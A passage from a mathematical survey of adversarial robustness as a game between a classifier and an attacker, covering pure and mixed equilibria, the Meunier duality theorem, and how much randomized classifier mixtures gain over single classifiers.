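Pal and Vidal trained small convolutional networks to separate two classes at a time, for all 45 pairs of classes in MNIST (handwritten digits) and in Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They searched for $v$ by gradient ascent on a smoothed count of the training images whose robust sets contain it. Besides FGM they tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten gradient steps and returns to the allowed ball after each. The average accuracies were:

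| Attack | Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FGM | None | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| FGM | Fixed $v$ | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| PGD | None | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| PGD | Fixed $v$ | 94.0% | 90.3% |

These accuracies fit the pattern of an equilibrium because the defense $v$ helps against both attacks, and FGM does more damage than PGD with or without it. But they are measured on the linear approximation around each image, not on the network itself. PGD follows the network's real gradients, so it is at a disadvantage when accuracy is measured against a flat boundary.

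For one pair of classes, zeros and ones, Pal and Vidal also report accuracy on the network itself, where PGD is the stronger attack, reversing the earlier order. Without a defense, FGM lowers accuracy to 63.0% and PGD to 47.7%. With $v$, accuracy is 95.6% under FGM and 75.1% under PGD. FGM is therefore not a best response on the real network, and the theorem's pair of strategies is not an equilibrium there. The shift still improves accuracy substantially, but 75.1% probably overstates the defense's robustness because the PGD attack ignored $v$. Ignoring $v$ makes no difference on a flat boundary, but on a curved one, an adversary who knows $v$ should follow the gradients of the shifted network.

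The defender also has to estimate $\varphi$ from a finite sample. Each of $n$ training images contributes one plane that cuts the ball of possible shifts. In $m$ dimensions, these planes make at most on the order of $n^m$ regions, and the count of protected images is constant inside each region. Pal and Vidal use this to show that the estimate of $\varphi$ is off by at most $4\sqrt{m\log n/n}$ on average, even at the worst $v$. For a fixed dimension, the loss from using the estimated optimum therefore shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 12,000 training images for two digits, the bound is about 3, which is uninformative because $\varphi$ is a share between 0 and 1. Pal and Vidal observed faster convergence than the bound implies. The bound also assumes that the defender finds the exact optimum on the sample, which their gradient search doesn't guarantee.

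### When more than one boundary is in reach

This theorem depends mainly on the assumption of local linearity. Pal and Vidal note that, for a network built from piecewise linear units, the assumption fails only for data near the places where flat pieces of the boundary meet. They call it reasonable because these places have measure zero, but it excludes everything within $2\varepsilon$ of them, and that region has positive volume and can be large in high dimensions. Their better evidence is plots, reproduced from earlier work, in which the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network looks roughly straight near many images, though each plot covers only two directions, one of them random.

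A small example shows this dependence. Suppose a classifier answers +1 between −1 and 1 and −1 elsewhere, all the data are at 0 with label +1, and both players can move an input by up to 1.25. For any fixed shift $v$, the adversary can move the input 1.25 in the same direction and push it outside the interval, so every fixed shift has 0% accuracy. Now suppose the defender plays 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The adversary has to move the input more than 0.5 to the right to beat $v=0.5$ and more than 0.5 to the left to beat $v=-0.5$. It can't do both, so accuracy rises to 50%. The adversary can keep it from rising further by moving 1.25 left or right with equal probability. This is matching pennies again, and randomizing over shifts now helps, although a defender free to choose any classifier would always answer +1.

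For real networks, whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed can depend on the data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) considers a finite game in which the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended network, and the attacker prepares its attack on a stand-in network of either type. With accuracies measured on CIFAR-10, the equilibrium is pure, and both sides choose the defended network. On ImageNet it is mixed, and the defender uses the undefended network about 22% of the time. Keeping the defender's choice hidden matters little, since revealing it lowered accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, by about one percentage point at most.

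### A linear classifier with robust and non-robust features

Balcan and colleagues let the defender choose the classifier itself, as long as it is linear. The output is the sign of $w\cdot x$, with no constant term. Given the label $y$, the features $x_i$ are independent of one another and have mean $y\mu_i$. Otherwise their distributions are arbitrary. The adversary may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The loss is not the 0-1 loss but the hinge loss, a surrogate that is zero only when a prediction is correct by a margin of at least 1, plus a charge for large weights:

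$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|^2,\qquad c>0.$$

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, so that the adversary can shift the two class means onto each other or past each other.

The usual minimax theorems need the loss to be concave in the perturbation, but the hinge loss is convex, so Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists by constructing one. They orient the features so that every $\mu_i\ge 0$. The adversary shifts each robust feature by the full budget toward the other class, $\delta_i=-y\varepsilon$, and each non-robust feature by its mean, $\delta_i=-y\mu_i$. A non-robust feature then has mean 0 under both labels. Because it is independent of the other features and the hinge loss is convex, giving it weight adds noise that can't lower the expected loss, and it increases the penalty on $w$. The defender's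 best response therefore gives it zero weight. The robust features still have means on the correct side, and their weights are zero or positive. Against such a $w$, the full shift of the robust features maximizes the loss and shifts of zero-weight features don't affect it, so each strategy is a best response to the other.

For example, suppose the labels are equally likely, with $x_1=3y$, $x_2=0.5y$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $c=8$. On clean data $x_2$ identifies the label perfectly, but it is non-robust. The equilibrium attack changes the features to $2y$ and 0. The defender then minimizes $1-2w_1+4(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which gives $w=(\tfrac14,0)$. If the adversary instead pushed $x_2$ as far as possible, to $-0.5y$, the feature would again identify the label, with its sign reversed, and the defender would respond with $w_2=-\tfrac1{16}$. If the players take turns best-responding and the adversary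 always uses the full shift, $w_2$ alternates between $-\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac3{16}$ forever.

The adversary must therefore limit how far it moves $x_2$, and it loses nothing by doing so because the defender gives $x_2$ no weight. As in the previous section, any penalty for moving $x_2$ would destroy this equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues also attribute their disagreement with Pinot and colleagues to the penalty.

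Only the defender's equilibrium strategy is unique. If $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are both equilibria, the saddle-point inequalities imply that all four combinations of attack and classifier have the same payoff. Then $u$ and $v$ are both optimal against $\delta_u$, and the penalty on $w$ makes the optimal classifier unique, so $u=v$. The attack can vary between equilibria. In the example, the adversary could leave the +1 inputs at $x_2=0.5$ and move the −1 inputs there too, without changing the defender's best response.

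Balcan and colleagues also call the equilibrium robust, meaning that its classifier gives non-robust features zero weight. Whether a feature counts as robust depends only on the distance between its class means. Two classes whose means are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart count as robustly separated, even though the adversary may be able to make their distributions almost coincide. Conversely, two classes with the same mean but very different shapes count as non-robust, even if no allowed perturbation could make them look alike. If every feature is non-robust, the equilibrium classifier is $w=0$ and makes no prediction.

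The equilibrium classifier can be computed directly, even though alternating training may not find it. The worst perturbation against a linear classifier raises the quantity inside the hinge by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and substituting this into the loss leaves an ordinary convex minimization in $w$. Balcan and colleagues tested this approach on synthetic data with one feature that matches the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features that together predict the label almost perfectly. The resulting classifier had 70% accuracy both with and without an attack, while alternating training produced one with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack.

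### When the best classifier is linear anyway

With normally distributed classes, the defender needs no restriction to linear classifiers. Suppose the two labels are equally likely and have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the features may be correlated, and let the adversary move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|$. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk among all measurable classifiers. It is the sign of $w\cdot x$ with

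$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\|w\|=\varepsilon.$$

Kumano credits close versions of this formula to papers from 2019 and 2020 and uses it as a target for a transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. After adversarial training on many such tasks, the transformer can approach the optimal rule for a new task from clean examples alone.

The formula also yields a pure equilibrium for the 0-1 loss. Let the adversary shift every +1 input by $-\tau w$ and every −1 input by $\tau w$. This shift is a best response because it has length $\varepsilon$ and points directly toward the boundary of $w$. After the attack, the means are $\pm(\mu-\tau w)=\pm\Sigma w$. For two normal distributions with these means and covariance $\Sigma$, the classifier with the lowest error rate has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma w=w$, so $w$ is also a best response. The unpenalized example with means 1 and −1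 is the one-dimensional case, with $\tau=1$.

Let $\mu=(1,1)$, with uncorrelated features of variance 9 and 1. Without an adversary, the best weights are in the ratio 1:9 because the second feature is less noisy. At $\varepsilon\approx0.79$ the solution is $\tau=3$, and the ratio becomes 1:3. The adversary uses most of its budget on the second feature, which the defender relies on most, so the defender reduces that feature's relative weight. Neither weight reaches zero while $\varepsilon<\|\mu\|$. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the defender drops some features altogether because the adversary has a separate budget for each feature and can erase a weak one without weakening its attack on the others.

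## Equilibria in mixed strategies

In Pal and Vidal's game, one attack is best whatever the defender plays, so neither player needs to randomize. In the three-point example, however, the best direction of attack depends on the classifier. If the defender has only $h_1$ and $h_2$, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one in mixed strategies. Meunier and colleagues proved that randomizing on both sides closes the duality gap for practically any base set. Their theorem guarantees an optimal strategy for the adversary, but not always for the defender.

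### The three-point example as a two-by-two game

The adversary has infinitely many attacks, but only one of its decisions matters: whether to move the half of the data at 0 to the left, which fools $h_1$, or to the right, which fools $h_2$. It moves the other half to 0 in any case, which fools both classifiers and costs the defender 1/2. The error rates are:

| | Adversary: left | Adversary: right |
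|---|---|---|
| **Defender: $h_1$** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Defender: $h_2$** | 1/2 | 1 |

As in matching pennies, each player does best with an even mix. If the defender plays $h_1$ with probability $p$, the adversary causes an error rate of $\tfrac12(1+p)$ by moving the data at 0 left and $\tfrac12(2-p)$ by moving it right. The defender minimizes the larger of the two by choosing $p=1/2$, where both equal 3/4. By the same calculation, an adversary who sends half of the data at 0 each way guarantees an error rate of 3/4, so the two even mixes form an equilibrium with that value.

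The adversary has to split the data at random because they all sit at 0. If they were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, it could send the inputs below 0 to the left and the others to the right. This deterministic map would have the same effect as tossing a coin for each input. The defender would still have to randomize, since either classifier alone would still have adversarial risk 1.

### Why a theorem about finite games is not enough

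Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in every game where each player has finitely many strategies, which includes some models of attack. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) applies the theorem to a finite game between an attacker and a classifier. Their payoffs do not sum to zero, but the players have the same best responses as in a zero-sum game, so linear programming can find an equilibrium.

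The game with a perturbation budget is usually infinite on both sides, because the attacker can move an input to infinitely many points and a neural network has a continuum of possible weights. Infinite games can have a duality gap even when both players randomize. In the standard example, two players each pick a natural number, and the larger number wins. If one player commits to a probability distribution over the numbers, the other can pick a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as desired. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), who call this game "guess the larger number", proved in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* that a minimax theorem holds for games with payoffs of 0 or 1 unless the payoff table contains triangular tables of unlimited size like the one for this game.

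A classification game can contain the same pattern. Let all the data be at 1/2 with label +1, and let the budget be 1/2, so that the adversary can reach every point from 0 to 1. The base set consists of the classifiers

$$h_n(x)=\operatorname{sign}\big(x(x-\tfrac1n)\big),\qquad n=1,2,3,\dots$$

Within the adversary's reach, $h_n$ outputs −1 strictly between 0 and $1/n$ and +1 beyond $1/n$, with boundary points at 0 and $1/n$. Suppose for the moment that a boundary point counts as correct. If the defender commits to a mixture first, the adversary moves the data so close to 0 that nearly every classifier in the mixture errs, and the error rate approaches 1. If the adversary commits first, the defender picks a large $n$ so that hardly any of the attacked data lie between 0 and $1/n$, and the error rate approaches 0. The duality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible.

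Whether this game has a value depends on how boundary points are counted. If they count as errors, as in the penalized game of Pinot and colleagues, the adversary moves everything to 0, where every $h_n$ errs, and the value is 1 regardless of who moves first.

Glicksberg's theorem of 1950 extends Nash's result to infinite games, provided that the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. Compactness means, roughly, that every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. *DUEL* (2026) applies the theorem to a game with a smooth payoff, in which one model sets visual reasoning problems and another solves them. The 0-1 loss is discontinuous at the decision boundary, so the classification game needs a theorem that allows this discontinuity and whose conditions on the base set are met by ordinary families of networks.

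### The set of reachable distributions

Meunier and colleagues start from the adversary's side, with the set of reachable distributions, $\mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)$. The pairing that makes a distribution $Q$ reachable works as a plan for moving probability mass. Formally it is a coupling, a joint distribution of an original labeled input $(x,y)$ that follows $P$ and an attacked one $(x',y')$ that follows $Q$, with

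$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad y=y'\qquad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This set is convex. If one plan produces $Q_1$ and another produces $Q_2$, an adversary who tosses a coin for each input to choose between the plans stays within budget and produces the average of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Deterministic maps lack this property, because the average of "all left" and "all right" in the three-point example is not a deterministic map.

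The set is also compact, if convergence of distributions means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. Two things could go wrong in a sequence of reachable distributions, and the budget prevents both:

- Mass could escape to infinity. But some compact region $K$ contains, say, 99% of the original data, and the points within $\varepsilon$ of $K$ then contain at least 99% of the data after any attack. If closed balls are compact, this larger region is compact too. Prokhorov's theorem then guarantees that some subsequence converges.
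- The limit could violate the budget. But the couplings behind the sequence also have a convergent subsequence, and the conditions $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ and $y=y'$ define a closed set. Couplings that stay inside a closed set have limits that stay inside it.

Closed balls are compact in Euclidean space, with any of the usual ways to measure distance, but not in infinite-dimensional spaces.

The same set has a description in terms of optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest average cost. Let the cost of moving $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ be

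$$c_\varepsilon=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ and } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A transport plan has infinite average cost if it makes forbidden moves for any positive share of the data. A distribution $Q$ is therefore reachable exactly when the cost of transporting $P$ to $Q$ is finite, in which case it is 0. Limiting a more familiar transport cost, such as average distance, would let an adversary leave most inputs alone and move a few very far.

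With this set, the adversarial risk of a mixture $\mu$ becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)} r(\mu,Q),\qquad r(\mu,Q)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell\big((x,y),h\big).$$

The original formula takes a separate supremum for every input inside the expectation, whereas this one takes a single maximum over distributions $Q$. The quantity being maximized is linear in $Q$, because averaging two attacks averages their error rates, and it is also linear in $\mu$. An attack achieves the maximum exactly when its plan sends almost every input to a worst point for $\mu$, so an optimal adversary can randomize only among equally bad points. For example, against the even mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, moving the data at 0 to −1 is as bad for the classifier as moving it to +1.

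### The duality theorem

The theorem applies to any finite number of classes and to base sets as large as the set of all networks with a given architecture. It requires the loss to be measurable, to lie between 0 and some fixed bound, and to be upper semicontinuous in the input for each classifier. Upper semicontinuity means that when a sequence of inputs converges, the loss at the limit is at least as large as the limit of any convergent subsequence of the inputs' losses.

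With two classes, the 0-1 loss satisfies this if each classifier is the sign of a continuous function and boundary points count as errors. In the example with $h_n$, counting 0 as correct makes the loss drop from 1 to 0 at the limit, which is what the assumption forbids. Under these assumptions, Meunier and colleagues proved that

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)} r(\mu,Q)\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon(P)}\,\inf_{\mu}\, r(\mu,Q).$$

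The proof consists of checking the conditions of a minimax theorem by Ky Fan. The theorem requires one player's strategies to form a compact convex set and the payoff to be upper semicontinuous in those strategies. The other player's strategies need only form a convex set, which mixed strategies always do.

To see why one compact side is enough, let $v$ be the left-hand side, the lowest worst-case error rate that mixtures can approach. For each mixture, take the set of attacks that cause an error rate of at least $v$ against it. If one attack belongs to all of these sets, an adversary who moves first can play it and guarantee an error rate of at least $v$, so the gap is zero.

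Each mixture has a collection of attacks that reach $v$ against it. Any finite number of these collections have an attack in common. Otherwise, the argument behind the finite minimax theorem would give a weighted average of the corresponding mixtures that holds every attack strictly below $v$, which is impossible because the average is itself a mixture and no mixture can do better than $v$. Upper semicontinuity makes each collection closed, and in a compact set, closed collections with this property must all share at least one member. This shared attack reaches $v$ against every mixture, so it is optimal for the adversary.

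This last step fails in the example with $h_n$ when boundary points count as correct. For any finite list of the classifiers, some point close to 0 fools all of them, but no point fools the whole infinite family.

The argument also requires the average of any two defender strategies to be a strategy too, so it does not cover games restricted to deterministic classifiers. Pydi and Jog note that Fan's theorem does not apply to their game, in which the defender picks a decision region. They use other means to prove that a pure equilibrium exists.

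A zero duality gap means that if the defender mixes optimally, an adversary who knows the data distribution and the base set but not the mixture can do as much damage as one who also knows the mixture. Pinot and colleagues describe the opposite situation for deterministic defenders, against whom a tailored attack does more damage than any attack fixed in advance.

The theorem also shows how much a defender loses by not randomizing. When the adversary moves first, the defender does equally well with or without randomizing. So if only the adversary may randomize, the duality gap is the lowest adversarial risk of a single classifier in the base set minus the lowest risk that mixtures can approach. In the three-point example, this gap is $1-\tfrac34=\tfrac14$.

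### Approximate and exact equilibria

The adversary always has an optimal attack $Q^*$, but the adversarial risk of mixtures may approach the value without reaching it. So in general the theorem provides only approximate equilibria, which pair $Q^*$ with a mixture whose adversarial risk is within $\delta$ of the value. An exact equilibrium exists if and only if some mixture reaches the value.

If the base set of classifiers is finite, some mixture of them minimizes the adversarial risk. A mixture is then a list of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and such lists form a compact set. Shifting a little weight from one classifier to another changes the error rate under every attack by only a little, so the adversarial risk is continuous in the weights and has a minimum on this set.

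For infinite base sets, Meunier and colleagues show that it is sufficient for the base set to be compact and for the loss on each fixed labeled input to be lower semicontinuous in the classifier's parameters. Lower semicontinuity is the mirror image of the earlier assumption, so the loss may jump down at a limit but not up. It ensures that when a sequence of successively better mixtures converges, the limit is at least as good.

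The 0-1 loss generally fails this condition on an infinite base set. Suppose a classifier's score for some input varies continuously with its parameters, and a sequence of classifiers labels the input correctly with scores that shrink to 0. The limiting classifier has the input on its boundary, which counts as an error, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1. Counting boundary points as errors gives the adversary an optimal attack, but it can leave the defender without an optimal mixture.

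This can happen in very simple games. Let half of the data have label +1 and be at 1, and let the other half have label −1 and be spread evenly between −1 and 0. The budget is 1/2. The base set contains the threshold classifiers $\operatorname{sign}(x-\theta)$ with $0\le\theta\le1$, which is compact. Whatever the threshold, the adversary does best by moving the +1 inputs left to 1/2 and the −1 inputs right by 1/2. A threshold below 1/2 then classifies all the +1 inputs correctly and errs on the −1 inputs that end up between $\theta$ and 1/2, while a threshold of 1/2 or more errs on every +1 input:

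$$R_{1/2}(\theta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12-\theta\big) & \text{if }\theta<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & \text{if }\theta\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The risk approaches 0 as $\theta$ rises toward 1/2 but is positive for every threshold. Mixing thresholds cannot bring it to 0 either, because the same attack is best against every threshold, so the risk of a mixture is the average of its members' risks, which is also positive. The game has value 0 but no exact equilibrium, although the threshold $\tfrac12-2\delta$ is within $\delta$ of optimal for any $\delta$ up to 1/4.

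Assigning boundary points to label +1 would make $\theta=1/2$ a perfect defense here. But the loss on +1 inputs would no longer be upper semicontinuous in $x$, so the duality theorem would not apply. No convention for boundary points makes a threshold classifier's 0-1 loss both upper semicontinuous in $x$ and lower semicontinuous in $\theta$. For a given label, the loss depends only on $x-\theta$, so meeting both conditions would make it continuous, but it jumps from 0 to 1. A bounded loss that rises continuously from 0 to 1 near the boundary satisfies both conditions.

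Descriptions of the theorem tend to blur this distinction. Meunier and colleagues ask whether a mixed equilibrium is always possible and answer "positively", but their formal corollary guarantees an exact one only if the defender's infimum is attained. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) credits them with proving that mixed equilibria exist and uses their result to derive existence in a slightly different training game.

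The distinction has little practical importance, because a defender loses almost nothing by playing a mixture within a tiny $\delta$ of the optimum. Networks stored on a computer also have weights of finite precision, so their base set is finite and an exact equilibrium exists, but there are far too many such networks to search.

### Earlier games with parametric players

Before this theorem, existence results for randomized players mostly limited the adversary to finitely many attacks or to a parametric family. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution. The learner draws its classifier's weights from its distribution, and the attacker draws the manipulated data from its own. Each player has its own cost function, with a penalty for extreme weights or for large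 manipulations, so the game need not be zero-sum. Rota Bulò and colleagues had spam and malware in mind, where attackers already randomize by adding dictionary words to messages or random strings to code.

The existence theorem requires compact convex sets of parameters and expected costs that are continuous and quasi-convex. Quasi-convexity means that if two parameter settings each keep a player's cost below some level, every setting between them does too. Stronger conditions, involving the second derivatives of the costs, guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

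Quasi-convexity is a restrictive assumption because averaging the parameters of two distributions is different from averaging the distributions themselves. Averaging the parameters of bell curves centered at −1 and +1 gives a bell curve centered at 0, which may be a terrible strategy even if the other two are good. Meunier and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing every distribution over the base set, which makes the expected loss linear in the defender's strategy for any loss function but also makes the strategy space much larger. Rota Bulò and colleagues, by contrast, get an exact equilibrium when their conditions hold, and they do not need the players' interests to be directly opposed.

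*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) defines the best attack on a set of classifiers as the one that minimizes the highest accuracy among them. This is the problem an adversary faces when it has to move first. An attack on the average of the classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective by this measure.

### Exact equilibria when every classifier is allowed

The threshold example has no exact equilibrium because its base set lacks a classifier that outputs +1 from 1/2 onward and −1 below. This problem does not arise when the defender may use any classifier. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) proved in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* that the game then has an exact saddle point for the 0-1 loss, with any number of classes and inputs in any Euclidean space. The defender may use any randomized classifier whose label probabilities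 are measurable functions of the input.

In this game too, the difficulty is showing that the defender has an optimal strategy. The cost $c_\varepsilon$ of moving an input jumps from 0 to infinity at distance $\varepsilon$. If it rose smoothly with distance, a formula from optimal transport would give an optimal classifier. García Trillos and colleagues therefore approximate $c_\varepsilon$ from below by a sequence of bounded, continuous costs, take the optimal classifier for each, and show that these classifiers yield a measurable optimal classifier in the limit. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) had already given a saddle point for three classes in which the adversary splits the mass of each class between two places, much as it splits the data at 0 in the three-point example.

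*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the transport formulas to convex losses such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural networks. For the cost $c_\varepsilon$, however, the paper assumes without proof that the optimal classifier is measurable. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves that a related training game has a Nash equilibrium if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

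An exact equilibrium for slightly wrong data may still have the wrong value and give the wrong classifier. If two equally common classes each sit at a single point, the value is 0 while the points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and 1/2 once the distance is exactly $2\varepsilon$. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example. When the adversary can bring all three classes to one common point, the optimal classifier must give each label probability 1/3 there, and the risk is 2/3. But the risk is 1/3 for every distribution in a sequence that converges to this one, because the adversary can never quite move the third class to a point that the others can reach.

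The theorem of García Trillos and colleagues also allows a penalty for moving points, so it covers the penalized game in which Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium. An exact equilibrium is easy to write down in the example with two normal distributions, where the means are 1 and −1, the budget is 0.5, and the adversary's penalty is $\lambda=1/2$ for each moved input.

The defender chooses between boundaries at −0.25 and 0.25 with equal probability. The adversary moves a +1 input at a point $x$ between 0 and 0.25 to $x-0.5$ with probability $1-e^{-2x}$. It moves a −1 input at a point $x$ between −0.25 and 0 to $x+0.5$ with probability $1-e^{2x}$, and leaves all other inputs unchanged.

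No other attack does better against this mixture, because no move has a positive net payoff against these two boundaries, as calculated earlier. The moves in this strategy have a net payoff of zero, so the adversary is indifferent between them and doing nothing.

No other classifier does better against this attack either. Before the attack, label +1 is $e^{2x}$ times as common as label −1 at $x$. The attack removes just enough +1 inputs between 0 and 0.25, and by symmetry just enough −1 inputs between −0.25 and 0, to make the two labels equally common from −0.25 to 0.25. The defender therefore loses nothing by guessing in that interval. Outside it, the more common label is still +1 on the right and −1 on the left, as both classifiers predict.

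The value of this equilibrium is 0.166, which was earlier only an upper bound for an adversary who moves first. The best deterministic classifier can guarantee no better than 0.234.

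## What a mixture gains over the classifiers it is made of

Equal-weight mixtures have lowered the defender's losses in two of the examples so far, for different reasons. In the three-point example, where attacks carry no penalty, the mixture helps because no single move of the data at 0 fools both classifiers. In the example with two normal distributions, it helps only because the adversary is penalized for moving points.

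### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the gain that is possible when attacks are free. Take a labeled input $(x,y)$ and a mixture that draws classifiers with probabilities $\mu$. Let $V(x,y)$ be the set of classifiers that the adversary can fool at this input, using a different perturbation for each if necessary. An adversary who saw the draw would cause an error with probability $\mu(V(x,y))$. An adversary who doesn't see it has to settle on one perturbed point $x'$, which fools only some of these classifiers. The matching penny gap is the difference between the two:

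$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mu\big(V(x,y)\big)-\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mu\{h:\ h(x')\ne y\}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero if one perturbation fools every classifier in $V(x,y)$.

A deterministic classifier has worst-case loss 1 at $(x,y)$ if it belongs to $V(x,y)$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the data and over the draw, in either order, therefore gives

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu}[R_\varepsilon(h)]=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mu(V(x,y))\big].$$

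The average over the data of the other term in the gap, the supremum, is by definition the adversarial risk of the mixture. Subtracting one from the other gives the identity

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu}[R_\varepsilon(h)]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}[\pi_\mu(x,y)].$$

A mixture's risk is the average risk of its members minus the expected gap, which is exactly what the defender gains by hiding which classifier was drawn. In the three-point example, the even mixture has a gap of 1/2 for the data at 0 and zero for the rest. Half of the data are at 0, so the expected gap is 1/4, and the risk falls from 1 to 3/4.

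A mixture beats every classifier in the base set $\mathcal H$ if and only if

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}[\pi_\mu(x,y)]\;>\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu}[R_\varepsilon(h)]-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_\varepsilon(h).$$

The right-hand side is how much worse the members are, on average, than the best classifier available. If the members are all optimal in the base set, any positive expected gap is enough. If an even mixture combines the best classifier with one whose risk is 0.1 higher, the expected gap must exceed 0.05. The condition only rearranges the identity, so it doesn't give the defender a way to find good members, but it shows that both their individual risks and their shared weaknesses matter.

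### Four points and linear classifiers

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in the plane where the budget is 1 and the base set contains all linear classifiers, this time with a constant term. Half of the data are at $(0,1)$ with label +1. The rest have label −1 and are split equally among $(-2.7,1.1)$, $(2.7,1.1)$ and $(0,-2)$.

Every linear classifier has adversarial risk of at least 1/3. If the adversary can fool it at $(0,1)$, its risk is at least 1/2. A linear classifier that is safe at $(0,1)$ and at two of the other points would need a boundary at least 1 away from $(0,1)$ on one side and at least 1 away from the segment joining the two points on the other, so the segment would have to be at least 2 away from $(0,1)$. But the segment between the two upper points passes within 0.1 of $(0,1)$, and the segments from either of them to $(0,-2)$ pass within 1.97. A linear classifier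 that is safe at $(0,1)$ is therefore vulnerable at two or more of the other points, and since each has 1/6 of the data, its risk is at least 1/3.

Two classifiers that reach 1/3 are

$$f_1(s,t)=\operatorname{sign}(0.825s+0.565t+0.537)$$

and its mirror image $f_2$, which has $-0.825$ in place of $0.825$. Their worst-case losses are:

| Point | Share of data | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
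| $(0,1)$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-2.7,1.1)$ | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(2.7,1.1)$ | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $(0,-2)$ | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Adversarial risk** | | **1/3** | **1/3** | **1/4** |

The whole gain comes from $(0,-2)$. Each boundary is 0.593 away from this point, so the adversary can cross either one, but reaching a point that fools both classifiers would take a move of at least 1.05. The gap at $(0,-2)$ is 1/2, and the expected gap is 1/12. At each of the two upper points only one classifier is vulnerable, a different one at each, so the gap is zero. Mixing classifiers that fail on different inputs therefore only averages their risks, and a gain requires inputs on which both are vulnerable, but to different perturbations.

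Every two of the four points are more than 2 apart, so a classifier that predicted +1 only within 1.35 of $(0,1)$ would have no adversarial risk. The mixture outperforms only the linear classifiers.

### From a risk of 1 to a risk of 0

The gap can be as large as 1. Suppose all the data is at the origin of the plane with label 1, and the base set contains every linear classifier whose boundary is exactly $\varepsilon$ from the origin and which predicts 1 on the origin's side. Each boundary touches the disk of allowed perturbations at a single point. The adversary can move the data to that point, so every classifier in the set has adversarial risk 1.

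But no two of the boundaries touch the disk at the same point. If the defender mixes $M$ of these classifiers with equal probability, any attack fools at most one of them, and the risk is $1/M$. If the defender draws the boundary's direction uniformly at random, the set of classifiers that any attack fools has probability zero, and the risk is 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this case to show that a mixture can have the lowest possible risk even when every classifier in it has the highest possible risk.

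Most of the gain in this example remains when the adversary's budget exceeds the distance to the boundaries. With a budget 1% larger, one perturbation fools about 4.5% of the directions, and with a budget twice as large it fools a third of them, while every single classifier still has risk 1. The shape of the allowed region matters more. If the budget limits the change in each coordinate, the region is a square, and almost every line that just touches it touches it at a corner. A perturbation to any one corner therefore fools a quarter of the directions, so the uniform mixture has risk 1/4.

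### Parallel decision boundaries

Mixing gains nothing when one perturbation is the best attack on every classifier in the base set. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct such a set by fixing a region $A$ and defining each classifier $h_r$ to output 1 within distance $r$ of $A$ and 0 elsewhere. If $A$ is the point 0 on a line, $h_r$ outputs 1 from $-r$ to $r$.

The adversary does best to move an input with label 0 as close to $A$ as the budget allows, and an input with label 1 as far from $A$ as the budget allows. If any allowed move fools $h_r$, this one does. The adversary doesn't need to know $r$ to make it, so the gap is zero everywhere. A mixture's risk is therefore the average of its members' risks, and at least one member does as well as the mixture.

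The threshold classifiers on a line also have this property, as do the shifted copies of a locally flat boundary in Pal and Vidal's game, so neither case needed randomization.

### Gains from a penalty

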